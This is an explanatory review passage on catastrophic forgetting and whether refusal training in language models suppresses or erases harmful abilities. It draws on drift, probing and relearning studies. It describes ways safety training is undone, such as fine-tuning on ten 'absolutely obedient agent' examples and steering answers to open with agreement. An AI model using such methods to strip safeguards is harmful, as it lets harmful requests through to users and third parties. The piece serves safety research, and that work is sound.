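# What Catastrophic Forgetting Research Shows About Whether Safety Training Is Shallow

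## Forgetting, refusal training and what "shallow" means

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier material after training on new material. Researchers have studied it since the late 1980s, mostly as an engineering problem. It now also bears on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests after the models have learned nearly everything else, so forgetting can happen at two stages. Refusal training may remove the model's ability to give harmful answers, or may only suppress it. Later training, by a customer or anyone else who has the model, may remove the refusals, or may only suppress them. People who call safety training "shallow" usually mean one of these possibilities, though not always the same one.

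### How a language model learns to refuse

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The calculation depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

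Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, divide this training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general-purpose representations from a very large amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains on smaller datasets, one after another. Developers usually divide fine-tuning into further stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, followed by preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own attempts.

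Refusals make up a small part of the post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning, and reports using 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5 percent) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5 percent).

Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has the model generate three answers to each harmful prompt, plus a refusal produced under a system instruction to refuse. If the three answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, those two become a training pair, with the refusal marked as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. Preference tuning then makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text. The recipe also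 mixes in ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, because otherwise almost all the short task requests in the training data would be paired with refusals.

In that recipe, the model writes the rejected answer itself, so it can give such an answer at that point in training. The training signal concerns only which text is more probable, and no term in it penalises keeping the knowledge behind the rejected answer. Training might still remove that knowledge as a side effect.

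A safety-trained model is a chat model after refusal training and before any later fine-tuning. Testers send it harmful requests and measure its harmful compliance, the share of requests it answers, which papers often call the attack success rate. Refusal is one of several safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after release. But a person who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards built into them.

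### Layers, hidden states and low-rank fine-tuning

A modern language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer updates that vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

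Because of this layout, a model can hold information that never reaches its output. For example, its hidden states might differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests while the readout gives that difference almost no weight. Researchers look for such differences with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the property lies along some direction in the space of hidden states, meaning that moving along that direction changes the probe's prediction.

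Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4 percent as many. The correction can change that matrix's output in at most eight independent directions.

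A low-rank correction can still change behaviour a great deal, but anyone who has $BA$ separately can subtract it from the merged weights and recover the earlier model exactly. Someone who has only the merged weights cannot do this, and for them, what the training erased is as uncertain as it would be after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen made catastrophic forgetting famous. They first trained a small network on the 17 sums that include a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. French (1999) reports the results in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. Within one to five trials on the new sums, the network's score on the old ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. After five more trials it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth trial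 the network got none of the old sums right.

People also forget when they learn something similar, but less abruptly. French compares the result with an older study by Barnes and Underwood, whose subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, still finds the contrast striking, because artificial networks rival people in other ways but almost completely lack the ability to keep learning without losing what they learned before.

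These networks forget because they store all the sums in one shared set of weights, with no separate place for 3+1. Training on new sums moves the weights from values that suit the old sums to values that suit the new ones, and the procedure doesn't check whether the new values still suit the old sums. French adds that the space of possible weights has cliffs, where even a small change badly disrupts earlier learning.

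The early studies counted an old pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its correct value. A network that narrowly missed on one unit therefore got the same score as a network with no trace of the pattern left. This measure can't establish French's claim that new learning "completely erased" the old knowledge.

### What is stored and what comes to mind

Psychologists had run into the same difficulty a century earlier. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus lists three then-current accounts of forgetting. In the first, which goes back to Aristotle, old images persist unchanged under layers of newer ones. In the second, from the followers of the philosopher Herbart, older ideas sink and weaken into mere tendencies to reappear. In the third, complex ideas crumble and some of the pieces are lost. Ebbinghaus saw little prospect of deciding between them by introspection, because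 no one can observe an idea that no longer comes to mind.

Ebbinghaus got around this problem by measuring how much work it took to relearn something. Using himself as the only subject, he learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and then relearned them to the same standard. Comparing the work of relearning with the work of learning the series the first time gave him "a measure for what has been lost as well as for what remains". The earlier learning saved him half the work after an hour, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month, even for series he could no longer recite. The share of the original work saved in relearning is now called savings.

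Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus' experiment, again on a single subject, over about 70 hours of learning and relearning, and got a similar curve. They also explain that the method fell out of favour for decades because researchers found it too unreliable compared with other measures of memory. It came back into use only in an improved form, in which learning stops at a lower standard, such as 50 percent correct.

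Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced savings to network research. By French's account, they retrained networks that seemed to have lost their old associations completely, and the networks often recovered them very quickly. Later work found that this did not hold for all catastrophic forgetting, and French calls the recoverable kind "shallow". An experiment with rats illustrates the other kind. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8, which French cautiously reads as a sign that the second lesson had erased the first. Rats that had learned both intervals side by side could switch between them rapidly.

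Hints, like relearning, can reveal a memory that a person fails to recall. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of words to 929 high-school students, with each word under a category heading, such as *cow* under "four-footed animals". At the test, half the students got a blank sheet and half got a sheet with the headings on it. On the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, the students with headings recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. Both groups had been treated identically until the test, so they must have stored the same information. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, that information was available to both groups but less accessible without the headings.

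They also checked whether the headings helped students guess words. For the list where the headings made the smallest reliable difference, they estimated that lucky guesses could account for about 0.16 of a word per student, less than a tenth of the gain. Research on networks needs a similar check, because a hint, a probe or a round of retraining can introduce outside information that is then mistaken for a recovered memory.

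### Suppression and erasure

Suppression means that a behaviour no longer appears, although the network still has what it needs to produce it. Erasure means that the network has lost what it needs and must learn the behaviour again as if for the first time. Spurious forgetting is forgetting that brief training or a small edit can reverse, because the knowledge is still there. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study it in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* and point out that measuring accuracy at a single moment in training doesn't show whether knowledge is hidden or erased.

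Papers define erasure differently, so the same model's knowledge can count as erased in one and suppressed in another. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay fixed. It therefore classifies unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) as erasure, though it acknowledges that a model can relearn some of that knowledge with light fine-tuning. Under the stricter definition, knowledge was never erased if it comes back much faster than a first-time learner could acquire it.

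### Two questions about safety training

Forgetting always involves an order. Ung and colleagues make this explicit: train a model on task A, then on task B, and the forgetting of A is

$$\text{Forgetting} = \text{Acc}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB}),$$

where $\theta_A$ stands for the model after the first task, $\theta_{AB}$ for the model after both, and $\text{Acc}_A$ for accuracy on the first. In one of their runs A was a set of questions that test for social bias and B a set of grade-school science questions. Accuracy on the bias questions fell from 98.0 to 54.6 percent, a forgetting of 43.4 points. When they trained in the opposite order, accuracy on the science questions fell by one point. The formula compares answers, so it cannot separate suppression from erasure in either direction.

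Safety training can be either the new task (task B) or the old one (task A). When refusal training is task B, task A is answering harmful requests, which the model learned to do through pretraining and learning to follow instructions. The question is whether refusal training erases that ability or only suppresses it. When refusal is task A, task B is any later fine-tuning, often benign fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful requests. Even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal, and the question is whether the later fine-tuning erases the safety training or only suppresses it.

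"Suppressed, not erased" is bad news as an answer to the first question, because the ability to do harm is still in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune them, edit them or find the right prompt can bring it out. As an answer to the second question it is partly good news, because a company whose customised model has stopped refusing may be able to restore the refusals with little effort, without repeating the original safety training. But the model will keep answering harmful requests until someone does this, and an attacker who wanted the refusals gone won't restore them.

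The questions are separate, but evidence on the second can bear on the first. Benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests, so it can hardly teach a model to answer them well. If a model gives competent harmful answers after such fine-tuning, the ability must have survived refusal training. This inference requires the answers to be competent, because a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense may raise the harmful compliance score, depending on the grader, without showing that any ability survived.

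### Four senses of "shallow"

French applied the word to forgetting. The safety literature applies it to what the model learned, and in at least four senses.

The plainest sense of "shallow" is *easily undone*. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is often enough to compromise a model's safety. Claims that safety training is shallow in this sense need to specify what undoes it, which people tend to leave out. A model may withstand one method, such as a prompt, a manual edit to the weights or a thousand steps of fine-tuning, but not another.

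Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it affects mainly the first few words of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with showing that training can often induce refusal by changing the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. A model writes each token to fit the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal, and training has little left to correct in the later tokens. If an attacker gets the answer to open with agreement instead, the later tokens have had little safety training. The same paper cites evidence that a safety-trained model and its pretrained original differ less as the answer gets longer.

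In a third sense, "shallow" means that the change is confined to a few directions in the hidden states or to the late layers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found localised components associated with refusal in particular model families. It cautions that these components suggest some refusal behaviour is modular but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

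Finally, safety training may be shallow because it *leaves the harmful ability in place*. On the first of the two questions, this means the ability is suppressed. Two hypotheses with the same initials, SAH, concern this sense of "shallow". The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that alignment may largely change the surface form of a model's interaction with users and leave its underlying capabilities much as they were. The shallow alignment hypothesis, as *EvalSafetyGap* states it, makes the more modest claim that some kinds of late training alter refusal more readily than broader knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence compatible with the modest version in selected models, but no proof that late training changes only style.

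None of these senses of "shallow" implies the others. A developer could train a model to break off and refuse in the middle of a harmful answer. Its safety would then no longer depend on the first few words, but it would still be able to produce the harmful content. A refusal that depends on a single direction might hold up well under ordinary fine-tuning but disappear when someone deletes that direction. A model could also have thoroughly unlearned a dangerous subject but have a refusal that is easy to undo. If someone undid it, the model would comply but couldn't give useful answers on that subject.

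Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that suppression can be shallow in one sense but not another, using a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs, and they trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. In the first version they froze the encoder, the part that produces the hidden numbers, so only the output stage could change. Restoring one number, the bias on B's output, then raised the network's ability to rank inputs with B above inputs without it from 0.504 to 0.820, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That suppression was easy to undo. It was also confined to the output stage, but only because the encoder was frozen. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias left the ranking score near chance (0.501),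 and the score of a linear probe on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The suppression was no longer shallow in the sense of being easy to reverse or confined to the output stage, yet more flexible predictors could still detect some information about B. This is a toy network, and a language model has far more places to store information.

### What suppression and erasure predict

Linear probes, representation drift and relearning speed can help tell the two apart. Researchers can fit a linear probe before the new training and reuse it unchanged (a frozen probe), or fit it again on the changed network (a refit probe). Representation drift is the gradual change during training in the hidden states a network produces for the same input.

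| Measurement | If the old behaviour is suppressed | If the old behaviour is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Refit probe | Reads the old distinction about as well as before | Does no better than on a network that never learned the old material |
| Frozen probe | Works if the hidden states have stayed put, and may fail if they have moved | Fails |
| Representation drift | Little movement, or all the old hidden states move together | Inputs the network used to tell apart run together, or inputs it used to treat alike come apart |
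| Relearning speed | Much faster than a matched first-time learner | No faster than a matched first-time learner |

The entries for drift depend more on the kind of movement than on its size. If every old hidden state shifts by the same amount, a frozen probe can fail badly even though the relations among the states, and the information in them, stay the same. Palit and colleagues study this kind of shift. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, test for the more damaging kind. They use an artificial grammar in which one meaning has several spellings, drop some spellings from the fine-tuning data, and check whether the network still gives a dropped spelling the same hidden state as one they kept.

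The results in each row can also mislead. Samanta and colleagues stress that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, because another type of probe might find it. A successful probe can also mislead, especially on the second question. Pretraining text contains a lot of material about what is and isn't dangerous, so a model may well separate harmful from harmless requests before any refusal training. Finding that separation in a model that has stopped refusing would then show only that what it learned in pretraining survived, so the result needs to be compared with one from the same model before its safety training.

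A test of recovery also needs inputs where the recovered behavior should be absent. Samanta and colleagues tried a second repair on their small network, which turned B's negative scores into positive ones. B's output rose, but it rose even more on inputs that had no B in them, and the ranking score was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The equivalent in a chat model would be a brief round of retraining after which it refuses both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as a request for a bread recipe. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests would be back to zero, but it might still be unable to tell them from harmless ones.

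## Fast changes in behaviour and slow drift in representations

Researchers can measure drift by running the same inputs through two copies of a model, one saved before the new training and one after. Choosing a distance measure is the hard part, because reasonable measures can give different answers about which of two models changed more. The result also depends on when the second copy is saved. A model's outputs can change within a few training steps while its hidden states barely change, so the same training run can look like suppression early on and like erasure much later.

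### How to measure drift

The most direct measure compares each input's hidden state with its own earlier version. If $h(x)$ is the old hidden state for input $x$ and $h'(x)$ the new one, the relative drift is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \|h'(x)-h(x)\|^2}{\sum_x \|h(x)\|^2}}.$$

At 0 percent the hidden states have not moved, and at 100 percent the typical movement is as long as the hidden states. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead uses the average cosine distance, which measures changes in direction but not length. The choice of measure may make little difference in practice. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a 48-layer language model on word inflection in seven languages, one after another. Changes in direction made up more than 96 percent of the squared drift on maths and code prompts with every training method Wu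 used.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put the old hidden states for a set of inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the new ones in the rows of $Y$, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

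where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when inputs that resembled each other before the training still do so afterwards.

CKA ignores rotation, uniform scaling and any shift that all the hidden states share. Suppose fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every hidden state, turning each one by 90 degrees. CKA would still be 1, and a refitted probe could recover everything it did before. But the relative drift would be 141 percent, and a readout fitted to the old directions would give meaningless outputs.

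This disagreement also occurs in real models, in a milder form. When Wu trained a single low-rank correction on all seven languages in turn, the hidden states for maths prompts drifted by 97 percent and CKA fell to 0.37. When Wu trained a new correction for each language and merged it into the weights, the hidden states drifted less, by 64 percent, but CKA fell further, to 0.13. CKA is also sensitive to outliers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a demonstration in which moving one input's hidden state brought CKA close to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

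A model can drift in either way without getting worse. In both of Wu's runs, the loss on correct maths answers fell slightly. Forgetting of the seven languages tracked drift only when Wu measured drift on each language's own test words, starting from the point where the model had just learned that language. The rank correlation was then 0.85, in a single training run. For refusal, the equivalent would be to measure drift on harmful requests rather than general text, starting from the safety-trained model.

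A third option is the distance the weights have moved, $\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| / \|\theta_0\|$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ are the weights before the new training and after $t$ steps of it. Computing this distance requires no inputs, but it poorly predicts forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a small image classifier in many different ways and checked which measurements predicted how much of an older task it forgot. Weight distance explained 34 to 58 percent of the variation, depending on how they computed it, and movement of the hidden states explained 52 to 55 percent. The change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96 percent.

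### Which layers change most

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), is the standard early study of where forgetting happens. They trained image classifiers of three designs on five categories of pictures (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and then on five others. The similarity between the hidden states before and after the second task, measured by CKA, stayed high in the layers nearest the input and fell sharply in those nearest the output.

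Ramasesh and colleagues backed this up by intervening on the layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it, so those layers already suited both tasks. After training on the second task, they reset blocks of layers to their earlier values. Resetting the highest layers recovered much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest layers recovered far less. They also found that two common remedies for forgetting, replaying old examples and penalising changes to important weights, worked mainly by keeping the upper layers stable. But this stability is not strictly necessary, because they also describe a method that tolerates arbitrarily large changes in the upper layers.

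If language models behaved the same way, this would support the idea that safety training is shallow, meaning confined to the late layers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. However, the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, as estimated by corrupting the signals between components. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) also reports large changes in the middle layers, with CKA similarity scores between 0.41 and 0.61.

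We also can't tell from a layer's drift where training changed the weights. In one of Wu's set-ups, training could change only a lookup table that the model reads at its second layer. Drift on maths prompts still grew from under 10 percent in the first half of the network to 36 percent at the last layer, because the frozen later layers amplified a small early change. Ramasesh and colleagues' resets are therefore stronger evidence than their CKA scores.

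### A grammar with deleted rules

These studies mostly compare a model before and after training. Luo and colleagues instead followed behaviour and hidden states step by step through very long fine-tuning runs. Because they used an artificial grammar, they knew exactly what the network had to represent.

In this grammar, the top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from a sequence. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

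Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token, for a million steps of 128 new sequences each. They then deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol at every level of the grammar and fine-tuned the network on sequences from the smaller grammar, for up to ten million steps. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules or replay any of the original data.

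At each checkpoint, they had the network generate 8,192 sequences, parsed them with the original grammar, and measured how often it had used a deleted rule. The share began near one half and soon dropped almost to zero. The network stopped using deleted rules in order from the bottom of the tree to the top. The time this took grew by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$ per level, where 3 is the number of expansions kept, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

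Luo and colleagues explain this pattern by the size of the training signal. Deleting a rule changes the probabilities of the next token, and a larger change produces a larger initial update to the weights. A rule near the top of the tree affects individual tokens only through several layers of further choices, so deleting it changes any one token's probability less. This explanation is well supported only for the bottom level. When they replaced the network with a simplified version whose internal features could not change, the bottom level took the same time as in the real network, but the higher levels took longer.

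To test the hidden states, they took a sequence built only from kept rules and replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. If the network still treats the two as synonyms, it should produce nearly the same hidden state for both sequences, giving a similarity score close to 1. For comparison, they also substituted a different symbol, which changes the sequence's meaning. After the network stopped generating the deleted synonyms, their score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps. It then began to fall towards the score for different symbols, at about the same time for all the levels they tested.

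Similar hidden states are only useful evidence if the network still uses them. So Luo and colleagues also gave the network sequences that used deleted rules everywhere except on the branch leading to the last token, and measured how well it predicted that token. To do well, the network has to interpret deleted rules without producing any, much as someone who has switched to American spelling can still read *colour*. The network's predictions stayed close to the best possible for a long time and got worse only when the similarity score fell. When the last token's branch also used deleted rules, its predictions got worse almost at once.

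Luo and colleagues suggest that behaviour changing faster than representations explains why people can often bring back a suppressed ability with an unusual prompt. Their own prompting test gives this little support. They gave the network the first half of a sequence, with deleted rules mixed in, and let it write the second half. Within the second half, it almost always used kept rules, so a prompt in the old style did not bring back the old behaviour even though the information was still there.

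### Why the learning rate separates them

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far each training step moves the weights. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales every update so that each weight moves by roughly $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small. How far a weight moves over many steps then depends on whether the individual moves are in the same direction.

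If each step pushes a weight the same way, the weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the direction varies at random, because each batch contains different examples, most of the moves cancel and the weight ends up only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ from where it started. To cover a fixed distance $d$, the two cases need

$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

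Wu describes the same scaling for whole tasks. Drift grows in proportion to the number of tasks when the updates point the same way, but only as the square root of that number when the updates are unrelated.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ a behaviour disappears after 100 steps and the representation behind it after 100,000. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the behaviour last ten times longer and the representation a hundred times longer:

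| Learning rate | Steps until the behaviour is gone | Steps until the representation is gone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

A run of 5,000 steps would remove the behaviour at either rate. At the higher rate, the noise would have moved the weights about 22 percent of the distance at which the representation is lost, compared with about 2 percent at the lower rate.

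Luo and colleagues checked the prediction at three learning rates $\eta$, from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The curves for generation coincided when plotted against the number of steps times $\eta$, and the curves for the hidden states coincided when plotted against the number of steps times $\eta^2$. Late in training, the weights' distance from their starting point also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as expected if noise drives the drift.

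Luo and colleagues tested whether the representations deteriorate because ordinary training keeps making the deleted rules less probable, even after the network has stopped using them. They changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token already about 3,000 times less probable than the top choice. This removed the average push against the deleted rules but left the variation between batches. Generation of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the hidden states deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

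They could also speed up or slow down the loss of the representations without affecting how fast the behaviour changed. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, moves the weights away from their old values over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is its strength. When that was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. A pull of the same form towards the old weights made them last longer, and when it was strong enough, a linear probe could read the deleted rules almost perfectly for the whole run. The network stopped generating deleted rules equally fast in every case. So suppressing a behaviour takes only a small movement of the weights, and a developer could do it while keeping the model close to where it started.

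### From the grammar to French, Turkish and code

Luo and colleagues repeated the three tests on ordinary text. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before step 100, but its ability to understand French lasted longer. To measure that ability, they compared the hidden state for a French sentence with the one for the same sentence with its words shuffled, because a model that no longer understands the language will process both in the same way. The two hidden states began to converge only after about 100 steps, and French context became less useful for predicting English at around the same time. Fine-tuning on French alone produced the same pattern with the languages reversed. English with Turkish gave a similar result, so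 the effect doesn't depend on the languages being closely related. The model also recovered French almost immediately if retraining began before the slow change in its hidden states.

The changes came in the same order as with the grammar, but the slow change still came early. A hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining. Luo and colleagues ran the learning-rate and noise tests only on the grammar, so it is unclear whether noise is what erodes the French.

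They then fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files rewritten to use a single style of indentation or of string formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". These models are the largest in the study but are still small compared with commercial chat models.

### Where refusal training might fall

Short training at a low learning rate should last long enough to change behaviour but end before the representations drift much. On this account, refusal training would stop a model from giving harmful answers while leaving intact most of the representations it needs to give them. But this depends on both the number of steps and the learning rate. In the bilingual model, the slow change began after about 100 steps at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-5}$. If the $1/\eta^2$ rule applied there too, a rate of $10^{-5}$ would delay it to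 about 3,600 steps, which a long post-training run could easily exceed. The ordinary examples in the mix, which far outnumber the refusal examples, would also contribute to the drift, because every update adds noise.

Those ordinary examples probably also protect much of the harmful ability. The deleted grammar rules never appeared again, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison still trains on chemistry questions, and one that refuses to write malware still trains on code. Whatever harmful answers share with harmless ones stays in use, so noise alone is unlikely to erode it, though knowledge with no harmless use is more vulnerable.

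Like the fine-tuning in the grammar experiment, refusal training keeps some of what a model already does and drops the rest. But preference tuning also trains directly against the rejected answers. The altered-loss test suggests that training against outputs need not damage representations, but Luo and colleagues tried it only on rules that were absent from the data, not on rejected examples. Their results also change when fine-tuning introduces something new. When they replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the network's predictions got much worse, then recovered in stages as it learned the new rules, with no long period in which only the output had changed.

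Reinforcement learning may disturb representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues used each method to train 3-billion-parameter models to similar accuracy on a new task. They then compared the models' representations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's, using a variant of CKA based only on each input's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. If the same holds for refusal training, harmful abilities are even more likely to survive it when developers use reinforcement learning. But the study trained models to get better at maths, science questions and tool use, not to refuse requests.

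The same reasoning applies when refusal is the older behaviour. A short round of benign fine-tuning could suppress a model's refusals long before noise affects the representations behind them. The grammar experiment is weaker evidence here, because its fine-tuning data included the situations where the network used to apply the deleted rules and trained it to do something else in them. In benign fine-tuning, any loss of refusal has to be a side effect of training on other things, and the grammar experiment doesn't show how quickly such side effects build up.

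## Forgetting caused by a shift that can be reversed

Side effects can build up within a few dozen training steps if every new example pushes the model in the same direction. The resulting forgetting looks severe but can leave most of the old knowledge in place. Palit and colleagues report an early sign of this from Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who found in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so unless it supplies the answer, the ability must still have been there.

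Prompting doesn't always reverse forgetting. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on a series of new tasks. Its score on a test of common sense dropped by 8.9 points when the prompt contained only the question, and by 34.7 points when the prompt also contained worked examples. The paper still concludes that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. It argues that fine-tuning mainly changes which task the model infers from a prompt, and does less damage to its ability to perform that task.

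### Ten examples against 100,000

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting". The work started from the puzzle of why a few examples can undo safety training, which typically uses more than 100,000. Following a method by Qi and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned the chat model Llama 2 7B on ten examples that told it to act as an "absolutely obedient agent" but contained no openly harmful material. After ten training steps, the model's rate of harmful compliance, counting every answer that wasn't a refusal, had risen from 0 to 99.8 percent. Equally brief training on ten refusals brought it down to 0.8 percent.

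They found a second puzzle when they trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on eight tasks in turn. One task was to classify central bankers' statements as hawkish or dovish. The model scored 71 percent on this task just after learning it, but 0 three tasks later, after learning to answer school science questions. It then trained on arithmetic problems, and its score returned to 62 percent. Arithmetic problems can't teach a model to classify these statements, so much of that ability must have survived.

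To find out what a model retains when it learns a new task, Zheng and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a birth city and an employer. They trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about people from that group. They then trained it to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this second task, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

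They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all the test questions right. A copy from the end of the second task, after 62,500 steps, still got 96 percent. The retraining questions did not include the birthday of anyone in the test half, so the model must have kept those facts through the fine-tuning.

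Zheng and colleagues build this check into their definition. Write $L_A$ for the loss on the old task, $\theta_A$ for the model after learning it, and $\theta_{AB}$ for the model after the new task as well. Forgetting is spurious if

$$L_A(\theta_{AB}) \gg L_A(\theta_A) \qquad\text{but}\qquad L_A(\theta_{ABA'}) = L_A(\theta_A),$$

where $A'$ is some further training data that shares no knowledge with either task. The biographies meet this condition, but it is hard to apply to the safety example that motivated the paper. The ten refusals directly teach the behaviour that the test measures, and the study did not give the same ten to a model without safety training.

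### What freezing the lower layers preserves

Zheng and colleagues attribute the early collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as learning the old task had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that learning. The changes in the hidden states began in the lowest layers and spread upwards.

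They also give a mathematical reason why such changes might spare knowledge. Suppose an update $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights $W$ satisfies $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$(Wx)^\top(\Delta W x') = x^\top W^\top \Delta W x' = 0,$$

so whatever the update adds to the layer's output is perpendicular to everything the layer used to produce. The old pattern is still there underneath the addition. But the proof is for a simplified linear network, and in their real network the updates came close to this condition only in the lowest layers.

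Their remedy is to freeze those layers while training on the new task. The table compares it with other methods that reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the new people.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Best rival that uses no old data | 22% |
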